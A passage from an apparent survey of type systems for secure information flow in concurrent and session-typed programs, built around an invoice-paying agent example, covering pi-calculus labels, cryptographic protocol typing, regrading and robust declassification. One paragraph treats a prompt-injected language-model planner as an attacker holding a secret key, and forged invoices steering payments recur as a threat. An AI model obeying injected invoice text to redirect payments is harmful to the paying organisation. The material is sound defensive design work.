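(x!v ; P) ‖ (x?y ; Q)    →    P ‖ (Q with v in place of y)
```

The value `v` can itself be a channel. In the invoice system, the planner could send the payer an order together with a fresh channel for the answer:

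```
Planner:   new r ; pay!(order, r) ; r?result ; P
Payer:     repeat pay?(o, c) ; c!done
```

After the first message, `c` in the payer stands for `r`. No other process has `r`, so none can intercept or forge the answer. Having a channel amounts to permission to use it, and processes can pass that permission on while the program runs.

Locks and shared variables can be represented as channels, so they need no constructs of their own. *Type-Based Information Flow Analysis for the Pi-Calculus* (Kobayashi, 2005) describes a lock as a channel that holds at most one empty message. A process takes the lock by receiving the message and releases it by sending the message back. A shared variable is a channel that holds the current value, and a reader takes the value out and puts it back. Rules for channels therefore also apply to threads that share memory.

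### Labels for contents and for traffic

A channel x needs two labels. *contents(x)* covers the values the channel carries, and *traffic(x)* covers the fact that communication on it takes place. With encrypted email, an outsider can see that a message was sent but cannot read it, so the contents are secret and the traffic is public.

With the program-counter label (pc) written as before, the simplest sound rules are:

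```
x!v ; P      passes under pc  if  pc ⊑ traffic(x) and label(v) ⊑ contents(x),
                                  and P passes under traffic(x)
x?y ; P      passes under pc  if  pc ⊑ traffic(x),
                                  and P passes under traffic(x), with y at contents(x)
P ‖ Q        passes under pc  if  P and Q pass under pc
if v then P else Q
             passes under pc  if  P and Q pass under pc ⊔ label(v)
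```

The condition `pc ⊑ traffic(x)` applies to receiving as well as sending, because other processes can detect when a message is removed from a public channel. After a receive, the pc rises to `traffic(x)`, because completing the receive reveals that a message was sent.

The rules are aimed at leaks like the following one, where `h` is a secret bit, `s` has secret traffic and `p` is public:

```
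Sender:   if h = 1 then s! else stop
Waiter:   s? ; p!ok
```

The waiter copies no data, because its message on `s` is empty and "ok" is a constant. But "ok" appears on `p` only if `h` is 1.

| Step | pc | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if h = 1` | public | the test reads `h`, so the pc rises to secret in both branches | – |
| `s!` | secret | secret ⊑ secret | passes |
| `s?` | public | public ⊑ secret; the pc then rises to secret | passes |
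| `p!ok` | secret | secret ⊑ public | **fails** |

The same thing happens with integrity. If a payer waits for an invoice from an outsider before sending a fixed payment, the outsider decides whether the payment goes out, even if the payer never reads the invoice.

### Channels that always deliver

The receive rule has an unpleasant consequence, which is that a process that has waited on a secret channel can never again send on a public one. This rejects a great deal of ordinary code, because waiting is how the pi-calculus expresses "first this, then that". To run `Q` after a secret-dependent conditional, the program has the conditional signal on a channel `c` when it finishes:

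```
new c ; ( (if h = 1 then work ; c! else c!) ‖ (c? ; p!ok) )
```

If `work` always finishes, both branches signal, so the arrival of the signal reveals nothing about `h`. The checker still rejects the program, because sends inside the branches force `traffic(c)` to be secret. The 1996 type system for sequential programs accepts the equivalent code, since it restores the pc after a conditional.

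A *linear* channel is one on which the program sends exactly once and receives exactly once. If the checker can establish this and rule out deadlock, the receive always succeeds, and the pc need not rise. To check the count, the checker divides the uses of a channel among the parallel processes. In the program above, the right-hand process receives on `c` once, and each branch on the left sends on it once. In the leaking example, the `else` branch does not send on `s`, so `s` is not linear and the old rule applies.

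Counting alone is not enough:

```
(x? ; y!) ‖ (y? ; x!)
```

Two processes can wait for each other forever even when each channel has one send and one receive. *A Uniform Type Structure for Secure Information Flow* (Honda and Yoshida, 2002) prevents this by including in each process's type a graph of which linear actions wait for which others. Two processes may run together only if their combined graph has no cycle.

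Their system also has *affine* channels, which carry an answer at most once, so a process waiting on one may wait forever. An empty answer on an affine channel counts as information because it might not have come, while on a linear channel an empty answer does not count but an answer that chooses between several options does. They use these distinctions to compute a *tamper level* for each type, a lower bound on the labels at which a process of that type can affect its surroundings. They then prove a noninterference theorem, that an observer cannot distinguish two processes of the same type if the type's tamper level may not flow to the observer's label.

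*Secure Information Flow as Typed Process Behaviour* (2000), by Honda, Vasco Vasconcelos and Yoshida, put secrecy labels on channels and tracked the order in which actions depend on each other. It translated Smith and Volpano's threaded language into the pi-calculus, and the translation suggested a type system that accepts more programs. Honda and Yoshida's 2002 paper builds on that work, treating a richer threaded language with procedures and a functional language for tracing dependencies. In each case, the noninterference proof for the source language follows from the one for the pi-calculus.

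### Locks and automatic checking

Linear channels do not help with locks, which threads take and release many times, or with Kobayashi's example of a bank account that keeps its secret balance on a channel `s`. Anyone may deposit money, and the deposit code takes the balance off `s`, puts the new balance back and sends a public acknowledgement. The acknowledgement always comes, so it reveals nothing about the balance, but the earlier pi-calculus systems reject this version of the program.

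Kobayashi generalizes "exactly once" to a *usage*, an expression that describes the order in which a program sends and receives on a channel. Each action in it carries two numbers. A *capability* says how strongly the process may count on the action succeeding, and an *obligation* says how urgently the process must perform the action. Lower numbers are stronger, and infinity means no guarantee or no duty. Two rules connect them:

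- Before it meets an obligation of level *n*, a process may rely only on capabilities of levels below *n*, and only finitely many times.
- A capability of level *n* requires some other process to have a matching obligation of level *n* or lower.

In the deadlocked pair above, let the receives on `x` and `y` have capabilities *a* and *c*, and let the sends on `y` and `x` have obligations *b* and *d*. The first rule requires *a* < *b* in the left process and *c* < *d* in the right one. The second requires *d* ≤ *a* and *b* ≤ *c*. Together they give

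```
a < b ≤ c < d ≤ a
```

which no finite numbers satisfy. The receive on `x` must therefore have capability infinity. The typing rule raises the pc after a receive only in that case, so only waits that might fail count as leaks.

An example with locks shows how the numbers are useful. Only privileged code can use lock `x` and anyone can use lock `y`, while `h` is secret and `l` is public.

```
Thread 1:   (if h = 1 then lock x ; unlock x) ; l := 1
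Thread 2:   lock x ; lock y ; unlock y ; unlock x
```

An outsider can take `y` and never release it. Thread 2 then hangs while holding `x`, and thread 1 hangs only if `h` is 1, so the outsider can infer `h` from whether `l` ever changes. Kobayashi's system rejects the pair because outsiders are not required to release `y`, so thread 2 is not guaranteed to release `x` and thread 1 is not guaranteed to get it. If thread 2 takes `y` before `x`, it never waits for an outsider while holding `x`, and the system accepts the pair.

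Timing remains uncovered, as Kobayashi acknowledges. His system also accepts thread 1 alongside this one:

```
Thread 3:   lock x ; unlock x ; l := 0
```

Under a round-robin scheduler, the locking can delay thread 1 so that it writes last only if `h` is 1. The idling threads in the previous section caused the same leak.

Kobayashi also gives an algorithm that infers the labels and usages from the program. He proves it sound and complete for his type system, and he implemented it in a tool. Honda and Yoshida have a separate typing rule for each kind of channel, so a programmer using their system would at least have to declare each channel's kind.

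### What the theorems compare

A pi-calculus process satisfies noninterference if changing its secrets produces an equivalent process, and equivalence can be defined in several ways. Matthew Hennessy and James Riely, in *Information Flow vs. Resource Access in the Asynchronous Pi-Calculus* (2002), use *may testing*, which treats two systems as equivalent if every observer's test that can succeed with one can also succeed with the other. May testing detects the leak in the waiter that sends "ok", because the waiter cannot send "ok" when `h` is 0.

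May testing misses leaks that only make a result less certain. Suppose one process offers "ok" on public channel `p`, and a secret process sometimes takes that message before the observer does. The observer *can* receive "ok" with or without the secret process, so the two systems pass the same tests. But if "ok" never arrives, the observer can infer that the secret process took it.

*Barbed* equivalences detect this. They require each step of one system to have a counterpart in the other, after which the two must still be equivalent and offer communication on the same visible channels. Once the secret process has taken the message, the first system no longer offers communication on `p`, and the second cannot reach a matching state. Barbed *congruence* requires the two systems to be equivalent in every surrounding program.

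| System | May a process send publicly after waiting on a secret channel? | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Hennessy and Riely | no | may testing |
| Pottier | no | barbed congruence |
| Honda and Yoshida | yes, if the channel is linear | a congruence relative to the observer's label |
| Kobayashi | yes, if the usage guarantees that the wait ends | barbed congruence in well-typed surroundings |

François Pottier's system (2002) is restrictive, but his proof method has been influential. Noninterference relates two runs, so it is awkward to prove by following one program step by step. As Sabelfeld and Myers describe it, Pottier extends the pi-calculus with pairs of processes, so that one program represents both runs. A pair marks where the runs differ. The types keep pairs out of public behaviour, so it is enough to show that each step preserves typing, which is a standard proof about a single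 program.

Kobayashi's proof instead deletes every secret value and every communication on a secret channel from a well-typed process. Two versions that differ only in a secret become the same process after deletion, so the proof then needs to show only that deletion does not change public behaviour. The hard case is a public message that the shortened process can send at once but the original can send only after waiting on a secret channel. The finite capability guarantees that this wait ends.

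### Attackers who ignore the types

Kobayashi's guarantee depends on the surrounding program passing the type check too. This is a reasonable assumption for components from one compiler, but it fails for an unknown program on a network, which can acquire a lock and never release it, send twice on a linear channel, or send a number where the type requires a channel.

Martín Abadi's *Secrecy by typing in security protocols* (1999) shows how a type system can account for attackers. It uses the *spi calculus*, which adds cryptography to the pi-calculus, and its typing rules guarantee that well-typed protocols do not leak their secret inputs. Everything an attacker can reach gets a single type, here called `Un` for untrusted, with so few restrictions that hostile code always type-checks. In the label lattice, `Un` values are public and untrusted, because an attacker may read them and may have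 written them.

Write `{v}k` for `v` encrypted with key `k`, and `Key(T)` for the type of a secret key reserved for messages of type `T`. A simplified set of rules looks like this:

```
1   x : Un,  v : Un         x!v is allowed
2   x : Un                  x?y is allowed, and y : Un
3   k : Un,  v : Un         {v}k : Un
4   k : Un,  m : Un         decrypting m with k gives a value of type Un
5   k : Key(T),  v : T      {v}k : Un
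6   k : Key(T),  m : Un     decrypting m with k gives a value of type T
```

An attacker starts with `Un` values, and every channel and key it creates can be given type `Un`. By rules 1 to 4, whatever it sends, receives, encrypts or decrypts also has type `Un`, so its code is always well typed. If the honest processes are also well typed, with type `Un` for every channel the attacker knows, then the whole system is well typed. It remains so at every step of execution, and no rule allows an unencrypted secret to be sent on a `Un` channel. The theorem therefore holds when the honest processes run alongside any attacker, without anyone having to type-check the attacker's code.

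Rules 5 and 6 are for honest processes that share a key. Encryption turns a secret into something that may be sent over an open network, and decryption restores the original type because only holders of the key could have produced the message. These rules keep the message itself hidden, but a stronger definition of secrecy also requires hiding whether two messages are the same. If equal messages had equal encryptions, a listener could tell that the same message was sent twice, so Abadi's rules require a fresh random value in each encrypted message.

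Public-key encryption complicates rule 6 because anyone, including the attacker, can encrypt with a public key. An honest sender follows the type declared for the key, but the receiver cannot assume that every sender did. The type system in Abadi and Bruno Blanchet's *Secrecy Types for Asymmetric Communication* therefore combines the declared types with further checks, some made while the protocol runs.

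Their definition of secrecy is also narrower than noninterference. It follows the Dolev–Yao tradition, in which, as Sabelfeld and Myers put it, a secret is indivisible and leaks only if a message contains all of it. Under this definition, a process that sends "ok" only when a secret bit is 1 does not leak the bit.

### Proving who sent a message

If the planner sends an encrypted payment order `{order}k` over an open network, an attacker who cannot read it can still record it and send it again, which could make the order take effect twice. Andrew Gordon and Alan Jeffrey addressed this problem in *Authenticity by Typing for Security Protocols* (2001). The programmer uses `begin` to mark the point where one process commits to something and `end` to mark the point where another relies on it. A protocol is safe if every `end` has its own earlier `begin`, whatever hostile process runs beside it.

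The usual protection against replay is a *nonce*, a fresh value that serves once. Here `net` has type `Un`:

```
Payer:     new n ; net!n ; net?m ; decrypt m with k as (o, n′) ;
           if n′ = n then (end o ; pay o) else stop
Planner:   net?n ; begin order ; net!{(order, n)}k
```

The type system requires each `end` to be matched by its own `begin`. The payer's `end` has no matching `begin` in its own process, so it relies on the unmatched one in the planner. The encrypted nonce transfers that `begin` to the payer, which can use it only after checking that the nonce equals the one it created. Each fresh nonce permits one such check. If the attacker replays an old message, it contains the wrong nonce and the payer stops.

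This guarantee is weaker than noninterference for integrity, because the attacker can still suppress a payment by blocking a message. Authenticity also does not depend on why the planner issued the order. If a forged invoice leads the planner to order a payment to the wrong account, the planner still executes `begin` and the payment counts as authentic.

### What the attacker must not be able to do

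The hostile process in these theorems can run any code, but only using the constructs of the calculus, so it cannot guess a key, recover part of a message from its encryption, or alter an encrypted message into another valid one. Real encryption prevents these things only with high probability and against attackers with limited computing time. Peeter Laud designed a type system, similar to Abadi and Blanchet's, for protocols that use a particular cryptographic library. Because that library has a provably secure implementation, the type system's secrecy result also holds for actual cryptography, including shared-key encryption, and for any number of sessions.

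The proof also assumes that the attacker can use only the channels in the model. If the payer writes decrypted orders to a log that the model omits, outsiders with access to the log can read the orders even though the proof is correct. Deployed agents have many such unmodeled channels, which a later section examines.

Finally, the attacker must not hold a secret key at the start. If the planner is a language model that reads invoices, a successful prompt injection gives an attacker control of a process that can use `k`, and the theorem does not cover that case. To apply the theorem, a designer has to treat the model as hostile, give it only `Un` values and channels, and keep the key in ordinary code that passes the type check. That code then receives the model's orders as untrusted data and needs some justification for acting on them.

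## Typing whole conversations between processes

Kobayashi's usages describe how a program may use one channel. A *session type* describes the order, direction and content of all messages on a connection, so a type checker can check an entire conversation. Kohei Honda introduced the idea in 1993, and programmers have since written session-type libraries for several mainstream languages.

### A protocol as a type

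In the invoice system, the planner sends payment orders to the payer, which answers each order before it accepts the next. With `?` and `!` as in the pi-calculus, the payer's side of the protocol is:

```
Pay   =  ?{ order(amount, account) : !{ paid : Pay,  refused : Pay },
            quit                   : end }
```

The braces list the available options, each with the protocol that follows it. The payer waits for `order` or `quit`. After an order it picks `paid` or `refused`, and either way the conversation returns to `Pay`. Swapping every `?` and `!` gives the planner's side:

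```
Pay′  =  !{ order(amount, account) : ?{ paid : Pay′,  refused : Pay′ },
            quit                   : end }
```

The type of a connection changes with every message. Once the planner has sent `order`, its end of the connection has the type `?{ paid : Pay′, refused : Pay′ }`, and the checker rejects code that sends on it again before receiving an answer. The checker also rejects an order without an account number, a payer that reports `paid` without an order, and a planner with no code for `refused`.

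Typing a whole conversation works only if neither process can copy its end of the connection, because two copies could be at different points in the conversation. Session types are therefore usually linear. Unlike the linear channels in the previous section, which carried exactly one message, a linear session can carry many, but each end belongs to exactly one process at a time.

A session type does not restrict what a process does with the information it receives. The payer can follow `Pay` exactly and still send the bank password to another process over a different connection. Derakhshan and Balzer (2022), in *Recursive Session Logical Relations*, give the example of a process that checks bank customers' PINs. It follows its protocol with the customer but also sends an attacker the result of each check. Session types do not ensure integrity either, since an order with an account number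 from a forged invoice has the same type as one with a number from a genuine invoice.

### Labels for several participants

In 2008 Honda, Nobuko Yoshida and Marco Carbone extended session types to conversations with more than two participants. The programmer writes one description of the whole exchange:

```
reader → planner :  invoice
planner → payer  :  { order :  payer → planner : receipt ; end,
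                      skip  :  end }
```

A participant's side of the conversation contains only the messages that participant sends or receives. The reader's side is `!invoice ; end`, and the payer's is `?{ order : !receipt ; end, skip : end }`.

Capecchi, Castellani, Dezani-Ciancaglini and Rezk added security labels to such conversations in *Session Types for Access and Information Flow Control* (2010). Both participants and data have labels, as the survey *Combining behavioural types with security analysis* (2015) explains. An access-control rule prevents participants from receiving data above their own label, so a public reader cannot receive the bank password. But the payer may have the password, and access control does not prevent its later actions from depending on it. The typing rules therefore also track information flow, including implicit flows through the conversation itself,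 such as a participant's choice between options. If the planner picks `order` or `skip` based on a secret, then whether a receipt arrives is also secret.

The survey notes that the security rules and the ordinary session rules interact. In the example, no participant tells the reader whether the planner chose `order` or `skip`, so the session rules require the reader's side of the protocol to be the same in both cases. Noninterference imposes the same requirement on any participant that is not allowed to know the choice.

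The 2010 system also permits controlled declassification, which would let the payer tell a supplier that an invoice has been paid even though the payment depended on a secret balance. *Information Flow Safety in Multiparty Sessions* (2011), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, uses a run-time monitor that blocks a process as soon as it tries to leak. A process is safe if the monitor never has to block it in any run. A single run can therefore show that a process is unsafe, but it cannot show that a process violates noninterference. Every safe process satisfies noninterference, but some processes that satisfy noninterference are not safe.

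### What a process has learned

In *Session Logical Relations for Noninterference* (2021), Derakhshan, Balzer and Jia returned to conversations between two processes. In their language, SILLsec, one process on each connection is the *provider* and the other is its *client*. A process provides on exactly one connection but may be the client on several, so the running processes form a tree with clients above their providers.

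Their example is a bank with customers Alice and Bob and labels ordered guest ⊑ alice ⊑ bank and guest ⊑ bob ⊑ bank. Neither customer's data may flow to the other.

Each process has two labels. Its *clearance* is the most secret level it may ever learn about, and this is also the label of the connection it provides. Its *running label* covers what it has learned so far and does the job of the program-counter label (pc). With `running` for the running label, the main rules are:

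```
send on x                          requires  running ⊑ label(x)
receive on x                       changes running to  running ⊔ label(x)
pass connection y over x           also requires  label(y) = label(x)
start a process with running
label r and clearance d            requires  running ⊑ r ⊑ d
```

Throughout the tree, a provider's clearance may flow to its client's, and a process's running label may flow to its own clearance. A provider can therefore always send to its client, and only messages from client to provider need a check.

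The following process checks Alice's access token and leaks the result. Connection `x` has label alice, and `y` leads to a process with label guest.

```
receive token on x ;
if token is right   then  send succ on x ; send s on y
                    else  send fail on x ; send f on y
```

| Step | Running label | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| receive on `x` | rises to alice | – | – |
| send `succ` or `fail` on `x` | alice | alice ⊑ alice | passes |
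| send `s` or `f` on `y` | alice | alice ⊑ guest | **fails** |

The other two rules block ways around this check. A new process must start at or above its creator's running label, so the process cannot start a helper with running label guest to send `s` or `f`. The bank also cannot hand a walk-in customer the connection to Alice's authorization process, because that connection has label alice and would travel over one with label guest.

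### Comparing two runs by type

To prove noninterference, Derakhshan, Balzer and Jia use a *logical relation*, which defines what it means for two programs to behave alike by going through the structure of their type. For functions, the usual definition is that two functions are related if they turn related arguments into related results. For sessions, the definition follows the protocol. Leaving out some technical detail, two processes are related at each type as follows:

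```
!{ … k : A … }   both send the same option k, and what remains of them is related at A
?{ … k : A … }   if both receive the same option k, what remains of them is related at A
end              both close the connection
```

Before each comparison, both processes run until they have to communicate. If they send a connection, the processes at its other end must be related too.

The definition applies to any part of a system. Let ℓ be the observer's label, and call a connection observable if its label may flow to ℓ. The relation compares messages only on observable connections between the part and its surroundings. On the remaining connections, the two runs may have different well-typed processes at the other end, which represent different secrets. The theorem is that every well-typed part of a system is related to itself, for every ℓ. This is noninterference, meaning that changing the secrets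 does not change the outgoing observable messages if the incoming ones stay the same.

The proof compares, across two runs, only the processes that can still affect something observable. These start out identical. When one of them receives a secret that differs between the runs, its running label rises to a label that may not flow to ℓ. The send rule then permanently bars it from observable connections, so the proof can leave it out of the comparison. The remaining processes are still identical in both runs.

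Sending never blocks in SILLsec, so a secret message may arrive early in one run and late in the other. Until it has arrived in both, the receiving process has a raised label in one run but not in the other. This mismatch complicates the proof, which therefore treats a process as if it had already received the message it is waiting for.

Linearity also removes the races described in the section on threads. Each end of a connection belongs to one process, so no two processes compete to write to the same place, and SILLsec needs no separate race analysis.

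### Why loops are the hard case

Every SILLsec program terminates, which excludes ordinary servers. The definition of the logical relation also depends on this restriction, because it assumes that each message leaves a smaller type. `Pay` violates that assumption because it returns to its original type after an order and its answer.

To allow recursion, Derakhshan and Balzer count observable messages instead. Any two well-typed systems with the same observable connections are related up to zero messages. They are related up to *m* + 1 messages if their next observable message matches and they are related up to *m* messages afterward. Two systems are equivalent if they are related for every *m*.

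Servers run indefinitely, so we care whether they keep responding rather than whether they finish. *Progress-sensitive noninterference* treats a failure to respond as observable. If one run can produce certain observable messages, a run with different secrets must be able to produce the same ones, possibly after more internal steps. Derakhshan and Balzer choose this stronger guarantee because leaks through hanging add up across parallel processes, as in the password applet in the section on threads.

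Recursion makes the running label a practical problem because the label never falls. Suppose the bank serves Alice and Bob in turn. After it receives Alice's token, its running label is at least alice, and alice may not flow to bob. The bank can never send Bob anything again, even in later rounds that don't involve Alice. In general, a server that has handled a secret request can never again answer a public one.

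The bank cannot simply restore its earlier label after each round, the way the 1996 type system restores the pc after a conditional, because whether and when a process reaches its next round can depend on the secret.

### Letting the label fall

In *Regrading Policies for Flexible Information Flow Control in Session-Typed Concurrency*, Derakhshan, Balzer and Yao (2024) allow a process to lower its running label when it calls itself or another process to continue, which they call *regrading*. Their example is a bank that polls two members of the public about whether to buy a share. In each round, an analyser receives a secret tactic, green or red, and then asks both participants through two surveyors. Under green the bank buys if either says yes, and under red only the first vote counts.

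The surveyors have clearance bank and the participants guest. When a surveyor receives a request from the analyser, the surveyor's running label rises to bank, and under the earlier rules the surveyor could not then pass the question to its participant. But the participants learn nothing about the tactic if the analyser always asks the same questions in the same order. With regrading, the surveyor makes a call as soon as it has the request, and the called code starts with running label guest.

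Two small changes to the analyser make this insecure:

| Analyser | Under green | Under red |
|---|---|---|
| careful | the first participant votes, then the second | the same |
| hasty | the first participant votes, then the second | only the first participant votes |
| reckless | the first participant votes, then the second | both requests go out together, so the second may vote before the first is even asked |

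The hasty analyser skips the second participant because that participant's vote cannot affect the result. An observer who sees the first participant vote twice in a row knows that the tactic was red. The reckless analyser sends the same requests as the careful one, but sends the second without waiting for the first answer. Under red, the second surveyor can therefore finish first, which never happens under green.

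Regrading to a label *f* is safe under two conditions, which apply to every secret that may not flow to *f*:

1. What the process does after regrading does not depend on the secret.
2. Whether the process reaches the point of regrading does not depend on the secret either.

The second condition fails for both faulty analysers. With the hasty one, the second surveyor gets a request only under green, so it reaches its regrading point only then. With the reckless one, the second surveyor has to wait for the first participant's vote under green but not under red.

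The type checker for their language, SINTEGRITY, enforces the conditions by comparing every pair of branches after a choice. Both branches must send on the same connections, receive on the same connections, and end by calling the same process. The contents of the messages may differ.

### Why regrading needs integrity labels

In the example, the surveyor regrades but the error is in the analyser, so checking the surveyor's code alone would not reveal it. The checker must therefore record which processes have passed the branch comparison before it lets them send to a process that regrades.

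SINTEGRITY records this in a second pair of labels, called integrity labels, from the same lattice. A process's *running integrity* is the lowest label to which it may drop its running label. If the running integrity is guest, the process may regrade to guest, so its branches must match whenever they depend on a secret that may not flow to guest. If the running integrity is bank, the process cannot drop below bank, and its branches may differ. Each process also declares an integrity label on the connection it provides, and this label is an upper limit on its running integrity.

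Integrity labels follow the same pattern as secrecy labels. A process may send on a connection only if its running integrity may flow to the connection's integrity label. When it receives, it joins that label to its running integrity, which may reduce how far it can regrade. The surveyors declare guest, so the analyser must have running integrity guest to send them requests. It must then pass the branch comparison, which the hasty and reckless versions fail.

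The integrity labels use a specialised form of the usual order, trusted ⊑ untrusted. A process with a low integrity label is trusted to keep its pattern of communication independent of secrets, and a less trusted process must not influence it. The labels do not track whether data came from a reliable source.

Processes with different policies can work together because the condition on the tree now covers both kinds of label. A provider's declared integrity must also flow to its client's, so its policy is at least as strict. The bank that serves Alice and Bob in turn combines two policies:

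```
serve Alice:   receive token from Alice ;
               if token is right
               then  send succ to Alice ; send statement to Alice's account ; serve Bob
               else  send fail to Alice ; serve Bob
```

| Part of the branches | Why it passes |
|---|---|
| `succ` or `fail` | both branches send to Alice once, and the same protocol follows either answer |
| the statement, sent in one branch only | the account's integrity label is alice, so it can never drop below alice and pass the secret on |
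| the call to serve Bob | it is the same in both branches |

The call lowers the running label to guest, and the bank can answer Bob. If the bank stopped after a wrong token from Alice, the comparison would fail, because Bob could infer the result from the bank's silence.

Every well-typed SINTEGRITY program satisfies progress-sensitive noninterference. The proof again uses a logical relation, but it must compare more connections than the observer can see, because a secret connection with a low integrity label can affect observable messages through the timing of a regrading process. On such a connection, messages must occur in both runs but may have different contents. Derakhshan, Balzer and Yao then show that related systems remain related when combined.

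### Order and measured time

The theorem assumes an observer who knows the source code, sees every message on observable connections and can tell which of two messages came first, even on different connections. It therefore rules out the leaks in the hasty and reckless analysers, which someone watching a single connection could not see.

The security guarantee assumes an observer who cannot measure time. A branch taken under red could send a thousand extra messages to a secret process that never regrades, and only then send the first participant its question. The branch comparison ignores these messages because they cannot affect whether anyone reaches a regrading point. But they delay the question, and anyone who can measure the delay learns the tactic.

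Even for message order, the theorem covers only which orders are *possible*, because it assumes a nondeterministic scheduler. As with threads, a fixed scheduler can remove some of these orders. Under round-robin scheduling, the thousand extra messages could also determine which of two unrelated public messages appears first. Unlike with threads, this leak is external, because each process inside the system waits on one connection at a time and so cannot turn that order into a value.

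### What has to be known in advance

The theorems for SILLsec and SINTEGRITY require every process to pass the type check, including those around the part under study, and they assume that the observer only watches. A hostile participant could send out of turn or keep using a connection it has passed on, and neither system has an equivalent of Abadi's type `Un` for such processes. Deployed agents often exchange messages with unchecked agents, a problem that a later section covers.

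The labels and the protocol of every connection must also be fixed before the program runs. This is hard for an agent whose next action depends on a language model, although some recent agent languages use session types, as a later section describes.

Processes can start other processes and pass connections on, so the system's layout can change while it runs. It always remains a tree, however, and each client's clearance is at least as high as its provider's. Because a provider has exactly one client, the planner and the payer cannot both query the same database directly.

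The theorems hold for any lattice of labels, so a designer can replace the secrecy levels with trusted ⊑ untrusted. Once a planner has read an untrusted invoice, its running label is untrusted and it cannot send an order to a trusted payer. Regrading lets the planner handle a standing order in the next round, provided it does so regardless of what the invoice contained. The invoice still cannot affect any payment, because regrading, unlike declassification or endorsement, preserves noninterference.

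## Raising trust and releasing secrets on purpose

Regrading preserves noninterference, but many ordinary programs have to violate it. A login page compares a guess with a stored password and shows whether they match. If the page runs twice with the same guess but different stored passwords, the public answers can differ, which noninterference forbids. The invoice system has the same problem with integrity. To pay a new supplier, the company must take the account number from the supplier's invoice, so an outsider's text influences a trusted payment order.

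Practical type systems therefore allow declassification (from secret to public) and endorsement (from untrusted to trusted) as deliberate exceptions. Neither changes the value itself. An ordinary assignment `x := e` requires `label(e) ⊔ pc ⊑ label(x)` for both confidentiality and integrity. Write *conf* and *integ* for the two halves of a label. Each exception drops one half of the requirement on `e` and keeps the whole requirement on the program-counter label (pc):

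```
x := declassify(e)   passes under pc  if  integ(e) ⊑ integ(x)  and  pc ⊑ label(x)
x := endorse(e)      passes under pc  if  conf(e) ⊑ conf(x)    and  pc ⊑ label(x)
```

The condition on the pc determines where an endorsement has to go. In the first section, the checker rejected `if invoice_amount < 500 then order := registered_account`. An endorsement inside the branch would not help, because the test has already made the pc untrusted. The program has to endorse the result of the test first:

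```
small := endorse(invoice_amount < 500)
if small then order := registered_account
```

This version passes. Outsiders can still trigger small payments, but the programmer has accepted that risk explicitly, on a line that a reviewer can find.

### Who decides what a program releases

An attacker may be able to steer a declassification that the programmer intended for another purpose. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, give this example, where `y` is public and `z` is secret:

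```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

By controlling `x`, an attacker can decide whether the program releases anything, and by getting a different secret copied into `z`, they can decide what it releases.

*Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced a condition that rules out both. Declassification is *robust* if an attacker who can change untrusted data learns no more than one who only watches. A reviewer then needs to consider only what the program releases when nobody tampers with that data, because tampering cannot make it release more.

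Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, illustrate a violation with a product of an untrusted number `u`, initially 0, and a secret `s`. With the declassification written out, the program is `p := declassify(u * s)`. These are the public results for two secrets and two choices of `u`:

| | `s` = 3 | `s` = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| `u` = 0 | 0 | 0 |
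| `u` = 1 | 3 | 5 |

An attacker who only watches always sees 0, but one who sets `u` to 1 reads the secret directly. Noninterference compares two runs, but a test for robustness needs four, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacks. If an attacker cannot distinguish two secrets under one attack, they must not be able to distinguish them under any other.

To enforce robustness, the type system's declassification rule also requires both `e` and the pc to be trusted. A release can meet this condition and still be unwise, as when a trusted program publishes its entire customer database. Myers and colleagues say that robustness is only part of the answer.

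### What a program may endorse

The password check fails the robust rule because the guess is untrusted and influences what the program releases. The usual remedy is to endorse the guess first:

```
1  g  := endorse(guess)
2  r  := (g = password)
3  ok := declassify(r)
```

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) showed that this remedy can create a new vulnerability. Suppose the programmer labels `guess` as secret. Faulty or malicious code elsewhere can then run `guess := password`, because secret, trusted data may flow to a secret, untrusted variable. Earlier type systems accepted this code, even though the program then compares the password with itself and admits an attacker who has never seen it.

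The mistake is in line 1, which treats the value as the attacker's own choice even though the attacker could not have known it. *Transparent endorsement* requires that whoever provided a value could have read it. If `guess` is public, the assignment `guess := password` fails the type check and the honest login still works.

In the four-label lattice, where "public" means readable by the attacker, the two extra conditions mirror each other:

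```
x := declassify(e)   also requires  e and pc to be trusted
x := endorse(e)      also requires  e and pc to be public
```

As a result, a program can neither declassify nor endorse a value that is both secret and untrusted, so the order of operations matters. In the login program, `g` and `ok` are public and trusted, and `r` is secret and trusted. If the program compared `guess` with `password` before endorsing anything, the result would be secret and untrusted, and the program could never show it to the user. Likewise, if an invoice planner combines the bank balance with raw invoice text, it can neither send the result to the supplier nor use it in a payment order. The planner has to endorse the relevant parts of the invoice before combining them with the balance.

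The same rule stops a subtler attack, which Cecchetti and colleagues take from earlier work by Wittbold and Johnson. A program picks a random secret bit `x`, sends it to a user with access to secrets, receives a bit `y` in return and publishes `x ⊕ y`, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 otherwise. The random bit is supposed to hide `y`. But the user can leak another secret bit `z` by sending `z ⊕ x` as `y`. The program then publishes `x ⊕ z ⊕ x`, which equals `z`. To publish the result under the robust rule, the program must endorse `y`, and transparent endorsement forbids this because `y` is secret.

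### Labels that name principals

With several parties, a single division into public and secret is not enough. In a sealed-bid auction, neither Alice nor Bob may learn the other's bid.

*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997), by Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov, addressed this with labels that name *principals*, which are people, organisations or programs that can own data and grant access to it. Each owner attaches a list of permitted readers. For example, the label

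```
{ Alice: auctioneer ;  Bob: auctioneer }
```

belongs to data that Alice and Bob both own. A reader needs permission from every owner. Owners may always read under their own policy, but Alice is not on Bob's list and Bob is not on Alice's, so only the auctioneer can read the data. Alice can add readers to her own list but not to Bob's. This controls who may declassify, but as Myers and colleagues point out, it does not prevent an attacker from *influencing* a declassification that an owner performs. Robustness covers that separately.

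*Flow-limited authorization*, the newer model that Cecchetti and colleagues build on, uses the same names for principals and labels. One principal *acts for* another if it has all of the other's authority. The principal Alice ∧ Bob has the combined authority of Alice and Bob. If data has confidentiality Alice ∧ Bob, neither can read it alone, and both must agree to release it. If it has integrity Alice ∧ Bob, neither can change it alone.

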